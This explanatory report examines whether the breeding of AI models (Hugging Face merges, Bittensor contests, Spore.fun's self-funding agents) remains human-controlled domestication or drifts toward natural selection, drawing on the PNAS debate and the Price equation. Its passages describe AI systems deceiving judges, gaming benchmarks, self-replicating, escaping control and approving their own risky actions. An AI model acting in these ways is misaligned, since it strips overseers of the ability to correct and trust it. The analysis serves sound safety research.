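Teutonic, on subnet 3, applies similar rules to pretraining, and the king gets all of the subnet's tokens. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* reports that Teutonic began on April 13, 2026 with a version of Gemma 3 with 0.9 billion weights and had 11 changes of king in its first 372 evaluations. The loss fell from about 13 to just over 5. Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, so guessing at random would give a loss of about 12.5, the natural logarithm of that number. The first king was therefore practically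 untrained, which made early progress easy. The project's plan lists an expected loss of about 2 for a model of this size.

The contest later produced a larger model, dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. *Bittensor Subnet 47* lists a plan to start its own pretraining from a Teutonic model. If that happens, a model chosen in the contest would have descendants outside it, though people made the plan.

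Gradients, on subnet 56, selects training methods instead of models. Learn Bittensor explains that since July 2025 miners have submitted fine-tuning code, which a validator runs on its own machines. Up to 32 miners compete for about a week, and everyone can see the code. A later entrant can therefore copy a winning method and change it, even if nobody uses the models it produced.

### Spore.fun: earning the right to reproduce

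Spore.fun linked reproduction to money more directly than any of these contests. Marvin Tong and the Phala Network team launched it in December 2024 as an experiment in which AI agents had to pay for their own computing and earn the right to have offspring. In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed the original agent's posts for four months, traced its descendants' transactions and interviewed two of the developers.

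Each agent was a language model with a memory, a cryptocurrency wallet and an account on the social network X. It began by issuing and promoting a meme coin, a token whose price depends mainly on attention. The agent could reproduce if the coin's total value reached $500,000, and had to shut itself down if that didn't happen in time, for instance within 14 days. A child received a copy of its parent's settings, and the design called for random changes to things like how often it posted.

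The original agent had two children, Adam and Eve. The next three generations had six, four and one. By May 18, 2025, all 13 descendants were gone and only the original agent was still running, with a coin worth $1.1 million.

The project's rules allowed people only to watch, but traders and developers both intervened. Traders and their bots bought up new coins the moment they launched, which left little for ordinary buyers. The developers responded with a patch that spread the money across seven launches, and later with one that launched coins in stages and abandoned any that looked suspicious. Programmers created these defences, rather than mutation and selection, although Hu and Rong compare the contest to an evolutionary arms race. The developers could also shut down any agent, and holders of a parent's coin voted on proposals for its children's characteristics, according to *A hybrid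 marketplace of ideas* (2025).

The children inherited their parents' settings but not improved weights, because every agent ran on the same language model throughout. Adam and Eve started with identical settings, yet within two weeks Adam opposed letting people help design his children and Eve welcomed it. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the agents' separate memories and to randomness in the model's output. Tong then wrote different rules for the two families, so any resulting difference between their descendants would have come partly from him.

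Selection could have improved the agents only if their inherited settings affected which of them reproduced. Hu and Rong found that hype had more influence than anything in the agents' original design. Even if some setting helped, 13 births would be too few to detect a modest advantage.

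## Is this still domestication, or the start of natural selection?

Spore.fun's founders wanted agents to reproduce without human help, but traders and developers kept intervening. In most automated breeding, by contrast, people start a program and then leave it alone for hours or weeks. In 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published a dispute about whether AI evolution is likely to stay under human control.

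In April, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued in *Evolvable AI* that AI systems may soon evolve by Darwinian selection and that this could end human control over them. Maarten Boudry replied in a letter titled "Domesticated, not feral", a shorter version of his essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* He thinks AI systems are domesticated, like dogs or wheat, because people still decide which of them reproduce. PNAS published a response from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry in July. Both sides think AI systems that copied themselves and competed without supervision would be dangerous, but they disagree about whether current practice leads to such systems.

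### Breeders and ecosystems

People keep control of reproduction in the breeder scenario and lose it in the ecosystem scenario. A farmer who saves seed from the best wheat plants is a breeder. The farmer's herbicide also makes the weeds in the same field evolve, because the weeds that survive it leave the most seed, but the farmer didn't choose those weeds and doesn't want them.

In an ecosystem, whatever copies itself best becomes common, whether or not it is useful to people. Müller and colleagues draw on decades of experiments with evolving computer programs, in which cheating, parasitism and deception appeared reliably, even in very simple systems. So the danger doesn't depend on AI becoming more intelligent than people. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies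 virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects even though it has no intelligence.

The statement also warns that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects for the ability to escape control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a purge deletes 99% of ordinary copies of a program but only half the copies of a resistant variant, which starts as one copy in 1,000. If the survivors multiply back to the original number between purges, the resistant variant makes up about 5% of the population after one purge, 71% after two and 99% after three. Resistance spreads this way only if the survivors can multiply by themselves. A merge that a breeding program has discarded can't do that, even if its file still exists.

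Müller and colleagues propose treating variants of a model as genetic material. According to *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026), these variants include fine-tunes, merges and adapters (small sets of extra weights that change how a base model behaves). The comparison suits the Hub, where people exchange all three.

AI evolution could also be faster than biological evolution, because a fine-tuned model passes on everything it learned in training, while a blacksmith's children don't inherit the muscles he built at work. The variation can also be deliberate. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* suggests that a language model could work out which functions it needs to survive and replicate, then find the code for them. It compares this to bacteria that pick up resistance genes from distant lineages instead of waiting for the right mutation.

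### Breeding for intelligence

Thousands of years of breeding have made farm animals easier to control, so it isn't obvious why breeding AI should have the opposite effect. According to the institute, animal breeders selected for traits that don't affect people's control over reproduction. A cow that gives twice as much milk, for example, is no better at escaping. AI developers select for cognitive ability, as measured by benchmarks, and greater cognitive ability may help a model deceive people or escape their control.

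Animal breeders call this kind of side effect a correlated response, because selecting for one trait also changes any other trait that tends to go with it. In an example with invented numbers, capability and skill at evading control both follow a bell curve across a large population of models, with a correlation of 0.3. The breeder keeps the top tenth. The table shows how many standard deviations the survivors' average moves on each trait.

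| What the breeder selects for | Change in capability | Change in evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Capability alone | +1.75 | +0.53 |
| Capability minus half of evasion | +1.53 | −0.36 |
| The same, using a test that has a correlation of 0.5 with real evasion | +1.55 | +0.08 |

If the breeder selects only for capability, evasion rises too, as the authors fear. Penalizing evasion in the score makes it fall instead, but reduces the gain in capability by about an eighth. If the test for evasion is poor, evasion rises slightly even though the breeder is selecting against it. The problem would be worse if capable models were also better at hiding their evasion from the test.

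Nobody knows the real correlation. Cheating is at least related to evasion, but the results from PostTrainBench and Britain's AI Security Institute don't clearly show that cheating rises with capability. The argument about intelligence is therefore plausible, but there isn't yet good evidence for it from AI systems.

### The case for domestication

Boudry and Friederich give the fullest version of Boudry's argument in *The Selfish Machine*, which predates the PNAS paper. They start from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, which are variation, heredity and differences in reproduction. They point out that these conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, so a population of wolves and a kennel of spaniels both meet them. AI breeding can therefore meet all three without producing anything selfish.

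Boudry and Friederich argue that the traits that evolve depend on who controls reproduction, which is also biologists' usual test of domestication. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. Dogs are a better model for AI. People bred many kinds of dog for obedience and low aggression, and dogs that attacked people were often killed or kept from breeding. This selection was severe, but it produced docile animals because the breeders wanted docility.

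The same reasoning applies to a developer who uses an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm may choose thousands of variants, but people decide when to start and stop it and what to release. They also have good reasons to reject systems that deceive or disobey them. In the strongest form of the argument, competition is reassuring. If models compete to be useful to people, fiercer competition selects more strongly for usefulness, and a model that pursued its own survival at its users' expense would lose customers to one that didn't.

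Boudry and Friederich also dispute how Darwinian AI evolution is. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which populations can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. Natural selection in its purest form works on small, undirected variations that pass from parents to offspring, whereas AI developers make large, deliberate changes and copy ideas from unrelated systems. Müller and colleagues find these same features alarming because they make evolution faster. Both points can be true, since deliberate variation makes the process less blind but also leaves people less time to notice a mistake.

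Boudry and Friederich caution that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". An army could breed AI systems to be lethal and still control their reproduction completely, just as people have bred dogs to fight. Boudry and Friederich also accept that AI systems could go feral, that is, escape human control and reproduce independently. Biology offers some support for that concern. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, explains that some domesticated populations have returned to the wild, even though domestication can leave organisms less able to thrive there.

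Feral AI might not evolve by natural selection either. Boudry and Friederich suggest that sufficiently intelligent systems would plan their own successors instead of leaving the outcome to blind competition. People could therefore lose control of AI's development without natural selection taking over, which makes their argument less comforting than it first appears.

### When competition makes the choice

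*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes an earlier argument that doesn't depend on AI systems copying themselves. It describes companies that still choose their AI agents but have less and less freedom in what they choose.

At first, people check an agent's work carefully. After months without a serious error, they remove the checks to save money. They then give the agent broader goals and more authority because competitors are doing the same. Some companies also loosen the rules, for example by telling an agent not to get caught breaking the law instead of telling it not to break the law. That agent can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and it can also break the law when doing so pays. If it does better as a result, other companies loosen their rules too, and a company that refuses loses business.

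A person approves each of these steps, but Hendrycks argues that natural selection still occurs because the agents that spread are the ones that win, not the ones people would ideally want. He expects the most influential agents to be selfish, pursuing their own interests with little regard for people. A few careful developers wouldn't prevent this, since less careful ones would outcompete them.

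Boudry and Friederich wrote *The Selfish Machine* largely as a response to Hendrycks. They argue that he uses "natural selection" in two senses, showing that AI development meets Lewontin's minimal conditions but then drawing conclusions that follow only if selection is blind. They also deny that competition has to make technology more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety, regulators enforce it and accidents are expensive. The security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards.

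They admit that AI is harder to regulate than a reactor, because it has many more uses, and so many more ways to fail, and its developers understand its inner workings less well. Responsibility is also harder to assign for open-weight models. When an airliner crashes, everyone finds out, and investigators can trace the fault to an airline or a manufacturer. A fault in a merged model may come from a parent several generations back, and the person who uploaded the merge may have no company, customers or anything else to lose.

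The contaminated merges on Hugging Face's leaderboard are a small real example of roughly what Hendrycks describes. Presumably few developers wanted models that had trained on the test questions, but competition for high scores spread them anyway. People were still able to trace and flag the models, and the fault was far milder than the selfishness he predicts.

In the Affine contest, miners submit models to try to beat a reigning model. A miner who believes a different kind of model would serve users better still has to beat the reigning model on the contest's score to get paid. The people who run the contest, however, can change the rules, and they have done so. In the wider market for AI, nobody has that power, except perhaps governments.

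### Rare failures and false signals

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeding can go wrong even while people control it. As AI systems become more complex, breeders will have to judge them by their outward behaviour, known in the paper as phenotypic evaluation. This can easily miss rare but catastrophic failures.

If a model fails badly once in 100,000 uses, a test of 10,000 cases has less than a one in ten chance of revealing the fault. If the model then handles a million requests a day, it will fail badly about ten times daily. Selection doesn't help, because nearly all candidates with the fault will score perfectly on that part of the test.

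In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that breeders have always worked this way. People bred dogs for millennia without knowing anything about genes, and only recently began changing genomes directly. He and Friederich had already acknowledged the risk, noting that potato breeders sometimes produced poisonous varieties when a dormant gene became active again.

That is a good answer to the claim that breeding without understanding can't work, but a weaker one to the concern about rare catastrophes. A hidden fault in one dog takes years to spread through a breed, while every copy of a model has the same fault from the moment someone downloads it. Dog breeders also lived with their animals for years before deciding which to keep, whereas no person looked at AC/DC's new models before the program selected among them.

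The second argument is that usefulness trades off against controllability. An agent that has to ask permission before every purchase is easy to control but not very helpful. ML Intern's headless mode, in which the agent approves its own risky steps, is a mild example of choosing usefulness over control. If users and developers keep choosing convenience, they will gradually select for systems that get less supervision, even if nobody intends to.

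The third point concerns deception, which the two sides define differently. Müller and colleagues argue that deceptive AI systems could gain leverage over people and use it to expand their abilities, including the ability to reproduce. Boudry replies that current models only appear to deceive. A moth with false eyes on its wings doesn't know what it is doing either, but its genes benefit because moths that fool birds leave more offspring. He sees no such feedback for a deployed language model, because its propagation doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. He also quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who says that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems struggling to survive.

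Boudry's reply is reasonable for an ordinary chatbot, but automated breeding can supply the feedback he says is missing. A merging program selects whole models, and any whose cheating the judge misses can become parents. Their descendants then exist because the judge was fooled. Like the moth, the models don't need to want to survive for this to happen.

This also weakens an objection in *The Selfish Machine*, where Boudry and Friederich suspect that arguments about deception are circular because an AI would already have to be selfish to hide its selfishness. Selection for whatever gets past a judge can begin with a harmless accident, such as a habit of formatting answers in a way that the judge misreads. Boudry and Friederich add that a truly Darwinian story would require deception to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it. None of the breeding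 experiments in earlier sections showed such a build-up, and a trick that works on one judge is much narrower than a general drive to escape human control.

### Does handing over the criterion hand over control?

Under Boudry and Friederich's criterion, nearly all the systems in earlier sections are domesticated. Even AC/DC, which wrote its own tests, is domesticated, because its developers could stop it at any moment and restart it with different settings. The same is true of Horizon, which itself chose what to publish.

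AC/DC's developers could always stop it, but they couldn't predict how a small change to its seed tasks would affect the result. When software writes the selection criterion, people lose some of their ability to steer the process but can still stop it. Being able to stop the process is enough for it to count as domestication. However, this ability protects people only if they notice when something has gone wrong, so the problem of rare failures applies here too.

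Publishing the weights also removes the ability to stop. When the AC/DC researchers end a run, they end the whole population, because no one else has a copy. Kyle Hessling can't do this with his merge, Qwopus-GLM-18B, because other people's copies would remain if he deleted his own.

Boudry and Friederich write that AI stays domesticated only if people follow overarching principles for planning its development when they decide which systems to copy and which to phase out. Nobody plans the Hub this way. People there choose models for their own reasons, such as needing one that fits on a graphics card with 12 GB of memory, and they can't control what others do with their results. The Hub therefore doesn't fit the breeder scenario very well, even if a person makes every decision.

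The Hub is probably best described as a case of "unconscious selection", an idea that Boudry and Friederich take from Charles Darwin. He placed it between deliberate breeding and natural selection. People favour certain animals and so change the breed without intending to. A shepherd who keeps his best dogs each year may have no plan for the breed, but after a century the breed is different. The Hub's users do much the same when they favour certain models.

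Unconscious selection still tends to produce things people like, which supports Boudry's prediction about the traits of AI systems. It gives less support to his confidence that people are in control, because no one is responsible for the overall result. The things people like also aren't always good for them, as the flattering version of GPT-4o showed.

Spore.fun came closer to the ecosystem scenario, but its results don't clearly support either side. Its agents were never feral by Boudry and Friederich's definition, because the developers could shut them down. The developers' struggle with traders and bots does resemble the erosion of control that Müller and colleagues describe, although most of the pressure came from people.

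### How close is the change?

In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a Quillette essay for general readers, Boudry accepts much of the theory. He agrees that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction, and that the debate about AI risk has paid too little attention to evolution. His main disagreement is about how close AI is to escaping domestication.

In their reply, Müller and colleagues point to reports that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions to do so. They acknowledge that this didn't result from evolution but argue that it makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible. But copying alone isn't enough for evolution. Boudry and Friederich observe that most computer viruses spread without mutating, so they don't adapt. An evolving population of feral AI would also need inherited differences that affected which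 copies survived, and somewhere to run for many generations. Unlike a feral pig, which can forage, a large language model needs costly computers and electricity, which it would have to steal, earn or persuade someone to provide.

In their original paper, Müller and colleagues asked whether AI is approaching a "Wuhan moment", a reference to the city where doctors first identified COVID-19. Boudry objected that the virus came from a lineage shaped by hundreds of millions of years of selection in the wild, whereas people have always controlled AI systems. Müller and colleagues replied that he had misread the comparison. They meant that scientists already knew the routes by which new diseases reach people, and that stricter rules could have constrained those routes. They agree that AI may be only at the first steps.

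Boudry's point about wild ancestry is less reassuring than it sounds. A virus had to evolve every one of its abilities, but a language model that escaped would already have many useful ones from its training, including writing software.

However, breeding large models is still much slower than some of the warnings assume. Hendrycks imagines AI systems changing hundreds or thousands of times an hour. AC/DC needed more than six GPU-hours for each generation, and its models were fairly small. A program with a thousand GPUs could go much faster, but it would be expensive enough for someone to notice.

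The evidence favours Boudry on timing for now. No published experiment has produced a lineage of AI models that evolved for long without people supplying the hardware and the rules. But he can't show that the change is far off. AI capabilities have been improving quickly, so an argument based on what current systems can't do could be out of date within a year.

### Central control and public weights

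Müller and colleagues want to restrict the replication of AI systems and change selection pressures so that deception gives no advantage. According to the institute's statement, the most important safeguard is to keep AI reproduction under centralized human control that is "absolute and complete". This follows from their argument about resistance, since control that works 99% of the time selects for systems that escape it.

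They justify acting now with the precautionary principle. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They go further than the declaration and argue that, because the possible harms include the collapse of society, the only acceptable approach is to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

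Boudry objects that precaution can also cause harm. He blames opposition to nuclear power for tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil fuel pollution. He also notes that several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, although COVID-19 caused far more clots than the vaccine did. But he allows that a precautionary principle aimed only at irreversible catastrophes might be justified.

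The Rio wording allows for this objection because it calls for cost-effective measures. Recording the parents of every published merge would cost very little. Requiring official permission for every fine-tune would cost far more and stop much harmless work, such as making a small punctuation model for a language that large companies ignore.

Central control is at least possible for closed models. A company that keeps the weights on its own computers can decide who copies them, and a government can set rules for a handful of such companies. Developers of open models decide whether to allow reproduction when they release the weights, and they can't reverse that decision later. The Hub could delete a model and every descendant it has on record, but not the copies on people's own computers.

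Controlling the supply of advanced chips wouldn't solve this either. It could limit the training of new base models, which takes enormous computing power, but merging existing ones needs only consumer hardware. Complete control would require monitoring a very large number of ordinary computers or ending the release of capable open-weight models. The second option is more realistic, but it wouldn't affect models already public.

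Boudry supports a narrower measure from the authors' list, a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild. This would target the step that both sides consider most dangerous and leave hobbyists free to merge and fine-tune models. But it would be hard to enforce, because the model and the software that turns it into an agent can each be legal and public before anyone combines them. A ban would deter companies and most researchers, but not someone who wanted to release such an agent anonymously. Boudry expects that people would then need docile, fully domesticated AI systems to hunt down the feral ones.

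## What would show that selection in an open ecosystem was no longer driven by people?

Both sides of the *PNAS* dispute agree that it matters who controls reproduction. This is easy to find out in a single project, because the owner of the computers knows who decided what. Nobody knows this for the Hub, where thousands of people and an unknown number of programs each make part of the choice, so the answer has to come from evidence about which models have descendants and why.

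### Why Lewontin's conditions don't settle it

Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection are variation, heredity and differences in reproduction. For heredity, Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, required that parents that contribute a lot to future generations tend to have offspring that do too. In a 1985 version, quoted in *Evolution and Natural Selection*, he required only that offspring resemble their parents.

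Open models already meet these conditions. They differ in skills, size and language. Laufer and colleagues found that models from the same family have much more similar tags than models picked at random, and that some family lines in their data are nearly 40 generations deep. Reproduction is also very unequal. Constellation Research quotes a count of 82,506 models derived from Google's, a little over half the number derived from Qwen's, while many models have no recorded descendants.

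The stricter 1970 wording is harder to check, but the contaminated merges on Hugging Face's old leaderboard probably met it, because they inherited the inflated scores that had helped their parent models get chosen.

None of this shows who is selecting, because the conditions don't specify why some individuals reproduce more than others. Lewontin notes that the individuals needn't compete. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster still becomes more common.

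Lewontin also describes experiments by the biologist Sol Spiegelman, who put RNA molecules in a test tube with an enzyme that copies them. When the mixture contained a chemical that slows copying, a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and ordinary RNA every 4.1. With unlimited supplies, the ratio of mutant to ordinary RNA would grow about 40,000-fold in an hour. Scientists chose the chemical, but nobody picked out the resistant molecules. Lewontin calls this natural selection. Someone else could reasonably call it a kind of breeding, and his three conditions don't distinguish between the two.

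### Four further conditions

Before it made sense to say that people no longer drove selection among open models, at least four more things would have to be true:

1. Software starts new variants without a person asking for each one.
2. Adoption by software leads to offspring. A model that programs choose becomes more likely to have descendants.
3. Money for the computing arrives without a person's approval.
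4. No person can reverse the outcome, or people could but don't.

The first condition is the easiest to meet. AutoMerger met it in 2024, but the bot ignored downloads when it chose parents. The second is harder because heavy use doesn't by itself give a model descendants.

The third is a matter of degree. Horizon's researchers gave it a weekly allowance, so they approved its spending in advance without looking at each job. One test is what would happen if everybody forgot about the program. It would stop on the renewal date if it depended on a subscription that somebody had to renew, but it could continue for years if it earned its own money. Spore.fun's agents were supposed to earn their own money, but none of the original agent's descendants lasted six months.

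For the fourth condition, reversing the outcome means changing which models have descendants. Developers can do that by no longer building on a faulty model, even if copies of it remain. In the near future, the more likely failure is that people don't notice a trend they could reverse.

The first three conditions correspond to some of the seven decisions in a breeding loop, while the fourth is about whether people can overrule those decisions later. This table shows who made each decision in the main kinds of system. The examples are Sakana AI's 2024 work for merge search, PostTrainBench for training agents and Affine for the paid tournament.

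| Decision | Merge search | AC/DC | Training agents | Horizon | Paid tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | People | People | People | People, but Horizon chose the products | People |
| Pay for computing | People | People | People | People, through an allowance | Miners, hoping to win tokens |
| Propose a variant | Software, from parents people chose | Software, from seed models people chose | Software, from base models people chose | Software | Miners and their scripts |
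| Build it | Software | Software | Software | Software | Scripts |
| Score it, and keep or discard it | Software, on a test people chose | Software, on tests software wrote | Software, on a test people chose | Software, on tests it chose or wrote | Software, by rules people wrote |
| Publish it | People | Not part of the loop | Not part of the loop | Software | Miners |
| Adopt it | Mostly people | Not part of the loop | Not part of the loop | Mostly people | The rules make the winner king, and miners train on it |

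Affine is the only system here in which a program's choice among published models largely determines the next parent, although people do more of the work on it than on AC/DC. AC/DC automates more of the scoring than any other system, but its models compete only with each other within one run. Counting the cells that mention software would therefore be misleading.

### Auditing a system for a lineage

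Rana and Singh, whose letter joined the *PNAS* debate in July 2026, argue that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems will be difficult to enforce without measurable thresholds. They want regulators to ask whether a system can become a lineage, as well as how capable it is. Their proposed assessment looks for five properties:

- **Replication.** The system can copy itself or start new instances on its own.
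- **Heredity.** Prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code or policies persist and pass to later versions.
- **Variation.** The system can rewrite, fine-tune, merge or otherwise modify what it passes on.
- **Selection.** Some versions do better than others through rewards, benchmarks, user engagement, sales, survival or evasion.
- **Access.** The system can act on the outside world through browsers, command lines, cloud services, robots or an institution's procedures.

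The list covers more than weights. Rana and Singh give the example of Continual Harness, an agent that improves its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run and can also update its model. Such an agent can pass on something useful even if its weights never change.

AC/DC has the first four properties but no real access to the outside world. Horizon had the last four, since it kept notes, data and code, varied its models, tracked their downloads and published them. It lacked the first because it made punctuation models and injection guards rather than new Horizons. Both systems have four of the five properties but would need quite different safeguards, so which property is missing matters more than how many a system has.

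For high-impact agents, Rana and Singh would require developers to keep lineage records of system prompts, memory states, tools, adapters, merges, reward models (which score outputs during training) and deployment settings. They would also make release conditional on limits. Agents could not acquire cloud computing by themselves or deploy themselves unsupervised. Agents would run in a sandbox, which restricts what they can reach, and a separate system would log their riskiest actions. Each variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke. Developers would also have to run preplanned shutdown tests to check that the agent still accepts correction in unfamiliar conditions.

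These are mostly yes-or-no rules, which makes them practical to audit, but they don't measure how much of the selection people still control. Revocation would also do little to stop people from running open weights. A hosting company could check the signature before running a model, but someone with a copy at home could skip the check.

The proposal also assumes that one developer is responsible for the whole loop. On the Hub, one person's program might merge models, another's might rank them and a third might install the winner in thousands of products. No single program would have all five properties, even if together they did. Detecting that kind of loop requires data about the population.

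### The Price equation

George Price, working in London, devised an equation around 1970 that tracks how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. For models, it is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄.

Here z is a model's trait, w is its number of offspring, and a bar means the average over all the parents. The first term measures selection. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive if models with more of the trait tend to have more offspring. The second term measures change during copying, such as a fine-tune that removes a language. Δz is the difference between a parent's trait and the average of its offspring's, and E means an average over parents.

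Gardner argues in *Price's equation made clear* (2020) that the equation is useful mainly as a general theory of selection, not as a way to predict evolution. That suits this problem, where the aim is to explain a change that has already happened.

Suppose people began h of a model's offspring and software began s of them, so that w = h + s. Covariances add up in the same way:

Cov(w, z) = Cov(h, z) + Cov(s, z).

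The equation can therefore separate the two sources of selection, even if both act on the same models at the same time.

In this invented example, the trait is a habit that judge models rate highly and people don't. A model either has it (1) or doesn't (0).

| Model | Trait | Offspring begun by people | Offspring begun by software | All offspring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
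| C | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

A covariance is the average of the products minus the product of the averages. For people, this is 0.5 − (0.5 × 2) = −0.5, so they selected against the habit. For software, it is 2 − (0.5 × 2) = +1. Dividing the total, +0.5, by the average of four offspring gives +0.125. If copying is faithful, the trait's average rises from 0.5 to 0.625. A direct count gives the same figure, since 10 of the 16 offspring have the habit.

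If people had started all the offspring and kept the same preferences, the average would have fallen to 0.25. People selected against the habit and started as many models as software did, but the habit still spread because software selected more strongly. With these preferences, the habit would spread if software started only a little over a third of the offspring. So the share of uploads that come from programs doesn't show who is driving selection unless we also know what the programs select for.

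Copying is often unfaithful, so the second term matters too. If one in three of A's and B's offspring picked up the habit during fine-tuning, the average would reach 0.75 instead of 0.625, and selection would explain only half of the rise. Laufer and colleagues found that the licence changed in 15% of about 320,000 parent-child pairs on the Hub, mostly in consistent directions. A licence can become more common this way even if the models that carry it have no more offspring than others.

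Software can also change a population through this second term. About 30% of derived models include a phrase such as "automatically generated" in their documentation, probably because common training libraries write a default page. These default pages could spread the phrase through the Hub even if no person or program preferred models that had it.

### When software is doing what people want

The split records who started each model, but not who wanted it. Within an AC/DC run, software starts every child model, so the human covariance is zero and all the selection counts as selection by software. But people wrote the rules, chose the seed models and could stop the run. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* similarly describes programs that evolve robots as models of artificial selection, not natural selection.

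Agents that work on request are harder to classify. Sharma and Abid asked ML Intern for a smaller prompt rewriter, and the agent started the training. Someone classifying that model from a log of commands would attribute it to software, although it exists because a person wanted it. According to Hugging Face's *Designing the hf CLI as an agent-optimized way to work* (2026), agents on the Hub act "almost always on behalf of a person".

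Mistakes of this kind can reverse the conclusion. Suppose half of the software-begun offspring in the example were made at a person's request. The human column becomes 3, 3, 3, 3, with a covariance of zero, so people are indifferent to the habit. If people requested all of them, the column becomes 3, 3, 5, 5, and people favour the habit. The average still rises to 0.625 in every case.

An observer could also mistake automated selection for human selection. A person may start a new model by fine-tuning the first one in a list, but the software that sorted the list may have largely determined which one they picked.

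A covariance also doesn't prove that software is selecting for the trait. C and D might share a permissive licence, and programs might be selecting them for that.

### Changing the criterion

A better test is to change what people ask for and see whether the trend changes. Suppose the people who run the programs in the example tell them to prefer models without the habit. If the programs follow the new instruction as strictly as the old one, the software column becomes 4, 4, 0, 0, and the trait's average falls to 0.125. If the average still rises to 0.625, something other than those instructions is driving the selection.

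The same people could instead stop paying. If the programs depend on that money, the offspring started by software disappear and the average falls to 0.25. If the programs continue with other funding, the average rises to 0.625, as before.

In Spiegelman's RNA experiments, for example, the mutant and the ordinary RNA both doubled every minute when the chemical that slowed copying was absent. Removing that chemical would therefore end the mutant's advantage, which means the chemical caused the selection, regardless of who or what we call the selector.

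Dai and colleagues ran something close to this test on AC/DC. When they left out one seed exercise, the evolved models' strengths shifted, though some of the difference may be chance because only one run left it out. The evidence from Affine is clearer, because changing one of its limits immediately turned two earlier losers into kings.

Trends can also outlast their cause. In *Fisheries-induced life-history changes recover in experimentally harvested fish populations*, researchers removed fish by size for five generations, which left one line 4.9 mm shorter on average than the others. Ten generations after they stopped selecting by size, the two lines selected in opposite directions no longer differed in length, but both were 1.5 mm shorter than a line from which fish had been removed at random. Comparing only the two selected lines would have suggested a complete recovery.

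Old software may keep downloading a model for years, and miners may finish training runs they started under the old rules, so a trend that continued for a few weeks would be weak evidence that people had lost control. A test on models would therefore need several generations and a control group.

Nobody can change everyone's criterion on the Hub at once, so researchers could instead compare places where people have more and less influence, as *Fishery-Induced Selection for Slow Somatic Growth in European Eel* did with fishing. Fast-growing eels did better in unfished water, while slower-growing ones made up most of the survivors under heavy fishing. But two families of models, like two bodies of water, can differ in many other ways.

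Hugging Face could test a small part of this question with a randomized experiment. The help text for its command-line tool includes examples for agents to copy, and one lists the ten most downloaded models. That example may already steer agents towards popular models. Hugging Face could show a random half of agents an example that sorts by recent release instead, then compare which models the two groups install and fine-tune. If the two groups chose differently, the people who edit the help text would still have some influence over which models spread. If they didn't, the agents' training or their users' instructions might explain their choices, and further experiments would have to separate the two.

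### What the Hub would need to record

Much of the necessary data exists in some form, but not all of it is public and little of it was collected for this purpose.

| Data needed | What the Hub has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's parents | Tags that name the parent and the type of change | Links that nobody logged, and unpublished generations |
| Date of birth | A creation date | Real dates before March 2022, when tracking began |
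| What uploaded it | The account, and an agent label on some requests | A public label for each model |
| Who wanted it | Nothing systematic | Whether a person asked for that model |
| What downloaded it | A public total, and detailed logs for some paying publishers | Public data on people and programs |
| Its traits | Tags and documentation | Consistent tests of behaviour |
| Who paid | Nothing systematic | The source of the money, and who approved it |

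Missing parentage records are a particular problem for the Price equation, because a parent looks less successful when one of its children isn't linked to it. Researchers can sometimes infer a parent from the weights, but *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* assumes that no intermediate generation is missing. That assumption would often fail on Affine, where miners keep most of their training versions private. Merges also need a rule for counting children, such as crediting each of two equal parents with half a child.

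Researchers would also have to decide whether to count compressed copies of a model as its children. Laufer and colleagues left these copies out of their family comparisons because other models are rarely derived from them.

Public download totals are weak evidence of who is choosing models. Hugging Face counts requests that only check a file's details without downloading it, so a program that checks for updates every hour can add 24 downloads a day without transferring the weights. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* describes a paid export that would help, since it lists each request with a scrambled user identity and the name of the software that made it, but publishers get this only for their own models.

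Hugging Face can probably already identify some of the uploads made by coding agents. An upload that an agent makes through the company's Python library should carry the same label as the agent's other requests. Claude Code alone had made 48.6 million labelled requests by June 2026. Hugging Face could in principle publish the number of labelled uploads, not just each agent's share of traffic, or attach a label to each new model.

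Such labels would be incomplete, because they depend on how the software identifies itself. They are also unstable. Requests from unrecognized agents rose from 5% of the labelled traffic in April to 60% in May, then fell to 38% in June, probably more because of changes in detection than changes in use.

A label also wouldn't show whether a person had approved anything. When an agent uses Hugging Face's tool to delete a model, the command must include a confirmation, but the agent can add it itself. The Hub could ask uploaders whether a person requested the model and who paid for it. An agent could answer those questions too, so researchers would have to check a sample of the answers by contacting the people named.
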